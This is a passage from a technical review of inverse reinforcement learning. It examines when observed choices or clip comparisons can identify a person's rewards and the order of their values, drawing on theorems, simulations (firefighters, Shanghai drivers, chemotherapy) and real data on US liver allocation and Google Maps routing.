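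Rolland and colleagues also treat rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, which could be the scores in a value grounding. They add columns for the features to the table. If no weighted sum of the features is constant across all steps, a table rank of 2|S| + d identifies the weights exactly. If some weighted sum is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 identifies the reward up to a constant.

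One example is a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. Without features, the rank was 552, far below the required 799. With three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the observer could recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. Of the results on multiple environments, this one bears most directly on ranked values because it gives the weights, although their order still depends on the units used to measure the features.

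These theorems assume that taking a given action in a given state has the same reward in both environments. That can fail when the reward depends on the outcome. Suppose a commuter books shared rides, and the chance of a fast ride rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Booking used to be worth 5 whether the commuter wanted only speed or only comfort, but now it is worth 8 if they want speed and 2 if they want comfort. An observer can avoid the problem by treating each kind of ride as a separate state with its own reward. The change then helps the observer tell which the commuter wants, because one who wants speed keeps booking, while one who wants comfort takes the bus, which is worth 4.

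Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose reward stays fixed while her environment changes, as happens when roadworks, new bridges or changed timetables alter her options. The observer must wait until she has adapted to each change, and must know how likely she thinks each outcome of her actions now is. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the idealised decision rule, though their results also cover a wider family of noisy rules.

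### What a deadline reveals

A fixed end date can partly substitute for a second discount factor, because only the immediate reward counts on the last step. If the college were certain to close before anyone could finish, someone who wanted a degree would not enrol.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies people who maximise causal entropy over a known number of steps, where each action has only one possible result. From a given starting point, the probability of each sequence of steps is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An observer can therefore find the difference in total reward between two sequences by comparing how often they occur. The observer must still work out the reward for each step from these differences.

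How far observations can narrow the possible rewards depends on the routes through the decision process. Suppose a woman is always either at home or at the office and must travel to the other place on every step, by road or by train. If her reward rises by 1 for every trip from home and falls by 1 for every trip from the office, then without discounting, the total rewards of all sequences with the same length and starting point change by the same amount, so she behaves as before. The observer can tell whether she prefers the road or the train, but not how much she likes going to work compared with coming home.

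If she can also stay at home for a step, sequences of the same length can contain different numbers of steps that start at home, so the shift in rewards would change her choices. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every combination of state and action can eventually lead to every other, a long enough record identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every possible loop. One place where the person can stay put is enough to meet this condition, because staying put is a loop of length one. The record is long enough if it covers at least twice the number of steps after which she could be in any state taking any action.

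The result can fail when outcomes are uncertain. If chance alone determines the next state, she can't act on a preference for one place, and her choices don't reveal even the totals. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to uncertain outcomes under further conditions, including that each state offers enough different actions to steer between the possible next states.

For example, Kim and colleagues say that a neuroscientist who builds a maze for mice should let them stay still. A person could supply comparable data in a game or a timed task that she repeats many times. The school-leaver chooses a career once, so no observer can watch her do it thousands of times. Where the data exist, an observer can infer the total reward of each step but still needs a grounding to divide it among values.

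### An experimenter who controls the roads

An experimenter could design suitable changes to the environment instead of waiting for them. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who wants to know a person's reward for being in each state. The experimenter can make any action lead to any state, and watches the person, who always chooses optimally.

Suppose there are 16 roads. The experimenter first creates an environment that groups them in pairs, where a driver on either road in a pair can stay there permanently or switch to the other. Her policy shows which road she prefers in all eight pairs at once. The experimenter then pairs the preferred roads in a new environment, and after four rounds only the best road remains. Four similar rounds identify the worst. The experimenter then sets the best road's reward to 1 and the worst road's to 0.

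On each of the other 14 roads, she can now stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst road with chance p and to the best road otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 − p. If she takes it at p = 0.5, the road she is on is worth at most 0.5, and the experimenter next tries p = 0.75. Each round halves the range of possible rewards, so seven rounds determine all 14 rewards to within 0.01. The whole procedure takes about 15 environments. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

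The only remaining ambiguities are those that Amin and Singh regard as superficial: the scale of the rewards, a constant added to them, and the possibility that the person is indifferent to everything. But this experimenter can change where roads lead but not what they are like, so she cannot separate two values that always rise and fall together.

Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who must choose from a limited list of environments. For each environment, they find the response that would rule out the fewest reward functions, then pick the environment where that number is highest. This method nearly matches the best possible strategy's guarantee while using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

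They illustrate this with mazes in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. An agent that always walks to square x might also like square y. If the experimenter adds walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent then goes to y, the experimenter learns how the two rewards compare. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Even the best method that used a single maze got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5 on average.

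Amin and Singh suggest studying people by asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. A driving simulator would allow more control. To learn how the driver ranks their values, the experimenter should choose roads that make the driver give up some of one value for another, since walls and detours alone change only what the driver has to give up to reach a place.

### Assuming one reward in every state

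Economists often cannot run such experiments, so they use the normalisation described earlier, which assumes a value for the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. For instance, van der Laan and colleagues note that it may be reasonable to give an outside option an immediate reward of zero. They also allow a more general assumption that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

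A short calculation shows why no data can contradict the choice of anchor. Suppose the economist assumes that the anchor action a₀ has reward g(s) in state s. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reward gives

V(s) = g(s) − α log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)],

where the average is over the states that a₀ leads to. This is one equation and one unknown per state. Because γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution whatever numbers the economist chose for g. That solution gives rewards for all the other actions and reproduces the observed policy perfectly.

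The error can lead to wrong predictions in other situations. Suppose the school-leaver wants only the degree, but an economist who knows that the job is worth 7 wrongly sets the reward for finishing to zero and so, as before, infers a reward of 9 for enrolling. If the government adds a bonus of 1 to the job, the economist still predicts her choice correctly, because the course is worth 9 and the job 8 under both the true and the inferred rewards. But if the college instead has a 4 in 9 chance of closing before she finishes, the economist still values the course at 9 and predicts that she will enrol 88 per cent of the time. The course is actually worth 5 to her, so she will enrol 12 per cent of the time.

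The wrong anchor is therefore harmless when a known bonus changes and the odds stay the same, but it can make a forecast badly wrong when the odds change. Comparing policies in the same environment requires no anchor, because all the rewards that fit the choices give the same differences between policies. Van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for these differences.

An anchor is assumed rather than inferred from the person's choices. If it determines whether learning or social standing ranks first, as it did for the school-leaver, the ranking is no more reliable than the assumption. A value grounding can sometimes justify an anchor, such as a reward of zero for dropping out, but only if the list of values is complete. If she also hates to quit and the list omits this, zero is the wrong reward for dropping out.

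### Comparing clips of behaviour

People can also judge behaviour that they did not choose. For example, an observer can show someone two short clips of a car driving and ask which is better. Most methods assume that the person adds up the rewards within each clip and prefers the clip with the larger sum, with Boltzmann-style noise.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt this. Suppose each step costs 1 until the car reaches its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a sum of −2, but most people would prefer the former. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, adding up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

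regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

where V*(s_t) is the worth of the state if the driver acts optimally from then on. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret, even if it ends unluckily.

If a person judges clips by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips of a given length provably identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The clips she ranks highest are those with zero regret, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. The result holds even if she makes no mistakes.

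Comparing clips by their summed reward may not reveal the best policy. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and a safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares sums without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her answers do not show whether she should gamble. Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot detect a constant added to the reward at each step, which matters when a task can end early. Changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves these comparisons the same, but a car that earns 1 per step will avoid its goal forever because reaching it ends the task. If each clip has only one step, the sums also contain no information about the discount factor.

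However, regret is the less informative of the two about the order of values. Potential shaping changes V* and Q* by the same amount in each state, so it leaves every regret unchanged. Suppose the school-leaver compares a clip of someone enrolling with a clip of someone finishing the course. The table shows her scores under both rules and under a third rule that adds expected future reward to the sum.

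| What she wants | Clip | Summed reward | Regret | Sum plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The degree | Enrolling | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The degree | Finishing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Enrolment | Enrolling | 9 | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Enrolment | Finishing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she judges by regret, she rates the clips equally, whatever she wants. Under either of the other rules, she prefers finishing if she wants the degree and enrolling if she wants to be enrolled. Likewise, the commuter could compare a fast, hard ride with a slow, soft one. She would call it a tie if she judged by regret, since both rides came from the same booking, but if she judged by what happened, her answer would immediately show whether she prefers speed or comfort.

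To test how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards in a delivery game as sums of money, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model had a log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answer the person gave, so regret did better but left much unexplained. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less realistic where people have less expertise.

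### Separating goals from beliefs

Someone who judges by regret can mislead the observer if she is wrong about the world. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a treasure on a grid where each step carries a small penalty. A person prefers a clip of an agent moving left because she thinks the grid wraps around and the agent will reappear on the right, near the treasure. In fact, the left side is a dead end. An observer who knows this, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that she wants something on the left.

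Marklund and Van Roy propose the rule in the last column of the table, which they call the bootstrapped return. It scores a clip by adding the sum of its rewards to V(s_T), the future reward the person expects from the state where the clip ends. They leave out the discounting that the table includes. The person's expectation can be wrong. In the treasure example, the observer fits both the reward and V to her comparisons, finds a high V on the left, and leaves the reward there unchanged.

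The reward and the expected future value, V, can be separated because clips vary in length. A clip with no steps shows only a state, so its score is V for that state. The score of a clip with one step is the reward for that step plus V for the next state. Comparing many such clips shows which part of a score comes from the reward and which from V.

The theorem behind this relies on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, always using the same picture of the world and of the agent's later behaviour. In this picture, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these axioms, some reward and some V together reproduce all her comparisons. They also prove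 that any such reward ranks whole futures as she does.

The long-run condition fits poorly with decisions that have permanent results, such as a fatal crash. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding imaginary states and actions to the model can repair some cases that violate the second axiom. The method still works if the person judges by summed reward, since the observer can then set every V to zero. It also works for judgments by regret, provided the person and the observer both have correct and consistent beliefs.

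People can make such comparisons quickly and can also compare clips on one value at a time, which helps an observer learn the value groundings. But the clips have to start from different situations to separate means from ends. If every clip begins with the school-leaver at the same point, shaping changes all their bootstrapped returns by the same amount, and her answers fit a reward for the degree and a reward for enrolment equally well. The observer has to ask a less natural question, such as whether she would rather be starting the course or finishing it. Even a clear answer shows how she ranks learning against standing only if enrolling serves only learning and finishing serves only standing.

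## Simulations in which the true values are known

Nobody can check an inferred ranking of the school-leaver's values against her true ranking, because nobody has a record of it. In a simulation, researchers choose an agent's values and weights themselves, generate its behaviour, run an inference method on the behaviour alone, and compare the inferred weights with the ones they chose.

The researchers also choose the agent's decision rule, which limits what they can learn. If the agent follows the rule that the method assumes, a failure counts against the method, since real people are harder to read. A success doesn't show that people choose as the agent does. A simulated agent cares only about the features its designers listed, but Rawat and Rust note that the features recorded for a real person inevitably miss things that person cared about. They also note that real demonstrations are noisy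 and sometimes suboptimal.

### Learning what each value means

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the inference into two tasks, the first of which is to learn the value grounding. An expert compares pairs of trips on one value at a time and grades how much better one is than the other. The grade y lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie:

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))),

where A(τ) and A(τ′) are the scores of the two trips on that value. The formula is the Boltzmann one for a choice between two options, but here y measures the strength of a judgement instead of a probability.

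For example, routes 1 and 2 score −1.8 and −2.1 on efficiency, which gives y = 0.574. An observer can recover the gap between the scores from the grade, because log(y/(1 − y)) = A(τ) − A(τ′), and log(0.574/0.426) is 0.3. If the expert had said only that route 1 is faster, the observer would not know the size of the gap, which affects a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the grades are exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the trips, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every trip, which does not change how any set of weights ranks the trips.

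People do not give scores like 0.574, so the study suggests asking them to rate each trip on a scale and using those ratings instead. How experts use the scale then determines the units, and therefore the order of the weights.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

The second task is to learn one agent's weights by maximum-entropy IRL. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces this family of methods to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and 2010. The algorithm starts with random weights, uses them to combine the value scores into a reward, and calculates the policy for that reward. It then compares how often this policy takes each action in each state with how often the agent does.

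Multiplying these visit counts by the scores for each step gives the average total on each value. The correction to each weight therefore amounts to

new weight = old weight + λ × (agent's average total − policy's average total),

where λ sets the size of the correction. If the agent's trips average −1.2 on sustainability and the policy's trips average −2.0, the weight on sustainability rises by 0.8λ. The algorithm repeats these steps with the new weights. Once the totals agree on every value, the weights stop changing, whether or not they are the agent's own.

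### Firefighters whose weights came back almost exactly

In the first test, a simulated firefighter works in a burning high-rise with seven possible actions and 1,200 states, which record things like the intensity of the fire and the firefighter's injuries. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. They conflict when the fire is fierce and the firefighter knows little about the building, because evacuating people then serves proximity but not professionalism.

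Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned the grounding from 10,000 graded pairs of action sequences. For each of six sets of weights, the learned grounding agreed with the true one on more than 98 per cent of 1,000 random comparisons. They then inferred the weights of six firefighters. The table shows four of the firefighters and the average totals their true policies earned.

| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Learned weights | Professionalism total | Proximity total |
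|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 4.53 | 3.28 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 4.64 | 3.15 |
| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 4.91 | 2.92 |

No inferred weight differed from the true weight by more than 0.002, so the values were ranked correctly for all six firefighters. A firefighter who cares more about professionalism earns more of it and less proximity, so different weights produce different totals for the algorithm to match.

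Conditions were ideal in two other ways. The firefighters chose noisily, by the same formula that the algorithm assumes, so their mistakes were informative. The algorithm also received visit counts calculated from each firefighter's true policy, which is equivalent to an unlimited record of behaviour.

A real observer would have to estimate these counts from a sample. In the study, average totals from 1,000 sampled sequences typically varied by 0.03 to 0.06. Moving 0.2 of weight from one value to the other changed the professionalism total by only about 0.13. As a rough estimate, an observer relying on that total could misjudge a weight by 0.05 to 0.1, which could easily reverse the ranking of values weighted 0.52 and 0.48, but not of values weighted 0.8 and 0.2.

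### Drivers whose routes fit the wrong weights

The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments as states. Simulated drivers care about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel times). Faster roads score worse on comfort. Each driver always takes the route with the best weighted total of the three. The learned grounding got every test comparison right. Learning it was easy here because each value corresponds directly to a recorded feature of the road.

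The inferred weights also reproduced the behaviour of all ten drivers. Visit counts matched exactly in every run, so the learned policy chose the same routes from every starting point, except where routes tied. Yet some of the weights were clearly wrong. The table shows the four drivers with the largest errors and one who weighted all three values equally. Weights are in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency, and the last column gives the share of random pairs of trips that the learned weights ranked correctly.

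| True weights | Learned weights (average of 10 runs) | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to correlated values, since fuel use and travel time are both lower on fast roads. The errors fit this explanation. Across all ten drivers, the weight on comfort was off by at most 0.08, while the weight on efficiency was off by as much as 0.22.

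It probably also mattered that the drivers made no mistakes, since error-free choices only narrow the ratio of two weights to a range. Correlation widens this range. The firefighters' values conflicted and their choices were noisy, so comparing the two tests does not separate the effects of correlation and noise. A test with noisy drivers on the same roads would help separate them.

The first and last drivers in the table are hard to tell apart even by their true totals. The first ignores sustainability and cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort, while the last gives all three values equal weight.

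| True weights | Sustainability total | Comfort total | Efficiency total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | −6.798 | −8.991 | −4.819 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −6.796 | −8.993 | −4.819 |

The algorithm nevertheless returned different average weights for them, possibly because their routes differ at a few junctions or because the runs started from different random weights.

### The order survived, but only on average

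The first driver's learned weights still rank efficiency above comfort and comfort above sustainability, as the true weights do. Across the ten drivers, 24 pairs of values have different true weights, and the average learned weights put all 24 in the right order.

The recovered order is encouraging, but the gaps between the weights are much less reliable. The first driver's true weight on efficiency is 0.34 higher than the weight on comfort, while the learned gap is only 0.04. The reported weights are averages over ten runs, with no measure of variation, so some runs may have put comfort first. An observer of a real driver would have one record of behaviour and no true weights to check the result against.

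The last driver does not rank the values, but the learned weight for comfort is slightly higher than the weights for sustainability and efficiency. An observer who sorted the weights would report a ranking that the driver does not have. To avoid this, the observer would need to know how much the weights could vary without changing the routes.

The wrong gaps can also lead to wrong choices on new roads. Suppose a new road scores 1 higher on sustainability than the first driver's usual route and 0.3 lower on efficiency, with the same comfort. The driver gives sustainability no weight, so they would refuse the new road. Under the learned weights, the road is better by 0.148 × 1 − 0.447 × 0.3 = 0.014, so an assistant would take it. It would make this mistake even though the learned weights put the values in the correct order and gave perfect predictions on the old roads.

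A smaller simulation by Cherukuri and Lala also recovered the correct order of the values on average. They inferred the weights on energy efficiency and comfort for a thermostat with three temperature settings, using noisy comparisons between policies. Over 20 runs, the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768 for true weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so this time the gap between the weights grew. They acknowledge that their method cannot represent people who rank values lexicographically.

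### A model that allows for strict priority

Hüyük and colleagues designed their method, Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI), for such people. It combines the three verdicts described earlier. Let Bᵢ be the chance that option x is clearly better than option y on value i, and Tᵢ the chance that the two are too close to call. Then

P(x chosen over y) = B₁ + T₁B₂ + T₁T₂B₃ + …

Bᵢ follows the formula given earlier, so it depends on the threshold εᵢ and on αᵢ, the person's consistency.

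The two-step method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues starts with named values and a grounding for each, whereas LORI fits the rewards themselves, along with their thresholds, to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The reward in first place has priority, but an observer has to look at what each reward responds to before saying which named value comes first.

### Choosing between cancer treatments

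Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. At each of 20 steps, a clinician gives chemotherapy or withholds it. Treatment shrinks the tumour by about 15 per cent per step but also lowers the white blood cell count, a measure of the treatment's toxicity. Apart from random variation, the count changes from w to

w + 1.2 − 0.15w − 0.4wa,

where a is 1 with treatment and 0 without. Without treatment it settles at 1.2/0.15 = 8, and with constant treatment it falls towards 1.2/0.55, or about 2.2.

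The clinician's first priority is to keep the average count at 5 or more, and the second is to keep the tumour small. The first reward is therefore the average count capped at 5, and the second is the negative of the average tumour volume. Because of the cap, any two plans with average counts above 5 tie on the first reward, so the choice often depends on the second. Without the cap, ties would be much rarer.

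Hüyük and colleagues generated 1,000 comparisons between treatment records using LORI's own formula, with thresholds of 0.1 and α of about 22. Suppose two plans both keep the average count above 5, and one has a tumour volume lower by 1. Each plan has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly judged clearly better on the first reward, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of a tie. The plan with the smaller tumour wins almost every tie, so its overall chance of winning is about 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If that plan's average count were 4.5 instead, it would almost always lose, however small the tumour.

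They compared LORI with T-REX and Bayesian IRL, which both infer a single reward. T-REX uses the same comparisons as LORI, while Bayesian IRL uses the treatment records of clinicians who chose at random half the time. The table shows how well each method predicted 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over five repetitions. The second column gives the error in the predicted probabilities.

| Method | Correct predictions | Error in probabilities |
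|---|---|---|
| LORI, two ordered rewards | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 0.103 ± 0.089 |
| T-REX, one reward | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 0.214 ± 0.007 |
| Bayesian IRL, one reward | 88.1% ± 0.95 | 0.323 ± 0.005 |

LORI did best on average, but its lead of 3.3 percentage points over T-REX is only slightly larger than its margin of error of 2.71. Its results varied far more than those of the other methods, perhaps because some runs found nearly the right rewards while others did little better than a single reward would. The policies learned from these rewards also varied. Judged by the true preferences, LORI's policy beat T-REX's in 69 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 15 points.

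The comparison also gives LORI an advantage unrelated to priority. Each of its rewards could level off at a learned maximum, as the clinician's first reward does at 5, while both single rewards were uncapped weighted sums of blood count and tumour volume. Some of LORI's lead may therefore come from the cap. Giving T-REX a capped reward would have separated the effect of the cap from that of priority.

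Hüyük and colleagues do not report how often LORI ranked the blood count first, so the accuracy figures measure how well it predicts, not whether it recovered the true order. LORI's better predictions make it plausible that it did, but earlier examples showed that a model can predict well with the wrong order.

### When the true preferences have no strict order

To test whether a good fit from LORI means that the person has a strict priority, Hüyük and colleagues repeated the experiment with a clinician who adds up the two values, with a weight of 0.8 on blood count and −0.2 on tumour volume. LORI still fitted two ordered rewards and predicted 96.9 per cent of comparisons correctly, against 97.0 per cent for T-REX, a difference well within the margins of error.

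LORI includes the single-reward model as a special case, so it can also fit weighted preferences. A high score from LORI is therefore no evidence of strict priority. An improvement over a single reward is better evidence, because that improvement appeared only when the clinician had a strict order. The comparison is fair only if the single reward is flexible enough.

Another experiment tested how many ranks an observer can detect. The simulated person had ten rewards in strict order, and LORI received 10,000 comparisons, ten times as many as in the cancer experiment. Its predictions improved sharply as the number of rewards in the model rose from one to three, more slowly up to seven, and not at all after that. The person's last three rewards decided so few choices that noise hid their effect, so an observer could not have detected them by checking whether adding rewards to the model improved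 its predictions.

A person's order may also depend on circumstances. In another test, one of the two cancer values came first for patients under 40 and the other for older patients. LORI had to estimate the age at which the priority switched and how sharply it switched. This is closer to a direct test of whether LORI can recover an order, although the observer already knew that the priority depended on age. Hüyük and colleagues graph the estimated and true priorities but don't give a number for the error.

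### Grouping a society by its values

All these methods infer one person's values at a time, or treat a group as one person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a shared grounding and sorts people into groups with similar weights. This reduces the number of rankings to learn, but people in the same group may not have exactly the same ranking.

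Each simulated person compares pairs of action sequences, once on each value and once overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall choices, then adjusts the grounding and each group's weights to fit the comparisons better. It repeats these steps, giving priority to an accurate grounding. It also learns a policy for each group, and the simulated people compare the behaviour these policies produce, so that later comparisons involve the kinds of choices the groups would make.

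The study used two simulated societies. The first had 15 firefighters with five sets of weights on professionalism and proximity. The second had 28 agents driving cars, with 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, respecting pedestrians' safety and avoiding bumpy roads. Each person supplied 200 overall comparisons and 200 comparisons on each value, half for training and half for testing. The table gives averages over ten runs. The baseline is an existing method that learns several objectives from comparisons.

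| Society | True sets of weights | Groups found | Overall choices predicted | Baseline: groups found | Baseline: choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 2 to 4 | 92.2% |
| Cars | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 5 to 9 | 89.0% |

For the firefighters, the algorithm found four groups in eight runs and the correct five in the other two. For the cars, it always merged many of the 14 sets of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wanted a short description of each society, so they intended some merging. The most similar groups in each run disagreed on only about 4 or 5 per cent of comparisons on average, so adding more groups might barely have improved predictions.

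Merging can hide an individual's order of values. In one run, the four groups of firefighters had weights on professionalism of about 0, 0.32, 0.55 and 1. The third group puts professionalism first, but only by 0.55 to 0.45. A member with weights of 0.48 on professionalism and 0.52 on the other value would fit this group well but have the opposite order. The study measures how well each group's weights predict its members' choices, but not how often they match the members' order of values.

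The grounding also contained errors. In the car society, the learned scores agreed with people's judgements of comfort only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 88 or 89 per cent for the other two values. A large weight on the learned comfort score may therefore partly reflect something other than comfort, so even the correct order of the learned weights could give the wrong order of the values as people understand them.

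In some runs, two groups had weights that ranked action sequences differently but led to the same policy. An observer who only watched these groups act could not have told them apart. The algorithm could distinguish them because it also used people's comparisons of behaviour that they would not have chosen themselves.

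## Studies of choices made by real people

No one knows the true weights that real drivers, doctors and survey respondents give their values, so a study of their choices needs another way to check the ranking it infers. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain that testing a model on trips left out of its training data measures how well it predicts the choices of similar people on the same roads. To test whether the model has recovered what people want, they write, researchers need either data with known parameters or an intervention, such as a new toll or a closed road. They find that evidence from actual interventions is still limited.

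### Who gets a liver

Hüyük and colleagues applied LORI, their method for inferring rewards in strict order, to liver transplants in the United States. They treated each transplant as a preference for the patient who received the liver over everyone else waiting at the time. Their data covered 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 livers, which produced 2,450,718 preferences.

That total overstates the evidence, because the data contain 3,942 decisions. Each decision about where a liver should go yields about 620 preferences, but nobody compared 620 pairs of patients to make it.

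Each possible match has a score on two values, benefit and need. Benefit is the number of extra days the patient could expect to live with this liver. Need is greater the fewer days the patient could expect to live without a transplant. The two conflict when the sickest patient would not gain the most.

Hüyük and colleagues first fitted a single reward with T-REX, the method they had also used for comparison in the cancer simulation:

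0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need.

Both values are in days, so we can compare the weights directly. One day of need counts for as much as 0.0137/0.0086, or about 1.6, days of benefit. LORI instead produced two rewards, each with its own threshold:

First: 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, threshold 0.8944
Second: 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, threshold 1.8830

The first reward depends almost entirely on need, and the second almost entirely on benefit. Two patients must differ in need by 0.8944/0.0139, or about 64 days, to exceed the first threshold. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a gap in need of more than about 65 days. Under the single reward, 104 extra days of benefit would outweigh a gap of that size.

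This sounds like a sharp cut-off, but LORI's formula is probabilistic, and the fitted model is quite noisy. Suppose patient A has the greater need, while patient B would gain 300 more days from the liver. The two sets of fitted numbers give A these chances of being chosen over B:

| A's extra need (days) | Single reward | Ordered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 38% |
| 65 | 16% | 49% |
| 130 | 31% | 71% |
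| 300 | 82% | 96% |

When the gap in need is 65 days, the ordered model makes the two patients about equally likely to get the liver. Because its ordering is strict, it barely responds when B's benefit rises further. With a gap in need of 130 days, if B would gain 600 more days instead of 300, A's chance falls from 31 to 3 per cent under the single reward but only from 71 to 70 per cent under the ordered rewards.

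The two models therefore agree that need ranks above benefit and disagree about whether the priority is strict.

### An order that may belong to the procedure

Hüyük and colleagues find that the inferred order, need before benefit, matches the way the US system works. The system offers each liver according to a score called MELD, which measures how sick a patient is but not how much the patient would benefit. Benefit enters at the next step, when the patient's doctors can refuse the offer and wait for a liver that would help their patient more.

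The match is good evidence that LORI describes where livers go, but much weaker evidence about anyone's values. The officials who wrote the rule might have cared most about benefit but chosen a sickness score because it was easier to measure, and the doctors might have cared only about benefit to their own patients. The records could still show need first, because the rule decides who gets an offer before any doctor can act on it. "Need before benefit" would then describe two steps taken by different people, none of whom had to rank the values that way.

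The UK's allocation policy uses estimates of benefit, and Hüyük and colleagues used the British method to calculate their own. If the same doctors worked under a rule that ranked patients by benefit, their records might suggest the opposite order.

To learn how doctors rank the two values, an observer could study only their decisions to accept or refuse offers. The 2.45 million preferences combine these decisions with the effects of the rule. In these preferences, a patient who never received an offer also counts as passed over by a decision-maker. Any other influence on a match, such as the distance between hospitals, can enter the fitted rewards only as noise or through its correlation with need and benefit.

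### Better routes without a ranking of values

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) developed the route model mentioned earlier to recommend the routes that people would choose. They counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the whole route someone had travelled. A baseline that combined expected travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.8 per cent of car trips worldwide. The inferred reward matched 49.6 per cent.

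Barnes and colleagues tried several forms of reward in nine cities and their surroundings, with these results for car trips:

| Form of reward | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| A separate number for each stretch of road | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate numbers combined | 50.3% |

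A weighted sum of features such as travel time, distance and road surface is the easiest of these to read as a set of priorities, but it improved least on the baseline. Most of the gain came from giving every stretch of road its own number. These numbers can show that people use a road more than its features would predict, but not why.

In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a popular road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model corrected the error by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. Anyone who read that reward as a measure of drivers' preferences would wrongly conclude that they valued the gate itself.

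Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of what their model learns will not reflect users' true preferences. The choice of behavioural model made little difference to accuracy. The Boltzmann-rational model matched 49.9 per cent of car trips in the nine areas, and a maximum-entropy model matched 50.1 per cent. A mixture, in which travellers consider many routes for the next ten steps and only the best one after that, matched 50.3 per cent.

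These gaps are too small to show much about how people decide. All these figures compare predicted routes with the routes people took, so by Tran and colleagues' standard they test prediction, not the recovery of preferences.

### Asking people to choose

Experiments let researchers offer trade-offs that seldom arise in everyday records. Consumer researchers have used choices between products to compare lexicographic rules with weighted ones. Hüyük and colleagues consider the evidence that people reason lexicographically plentiful, citing 2007 papers by Kohli and Jedidi and by Yee and colleagues. One of Kohli and Jedidi's variants lets a person treat two products as equal on an attribute even though they differ, much as a threshold does. Later methods also let the order of attributes depend on the products being compared. For instance, a shopper might compare phones on price first, then on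 battery life if both are cheap or on the camera if both are expensive.

Most of these methods start from a list of attributes and infer only their order. Such a list is easier to make for phones than for moral values, because sellers state a phone's price and battery life. But, as with the hotels, choices that fit a lexicographic rule well can also come from steeply declining weights.

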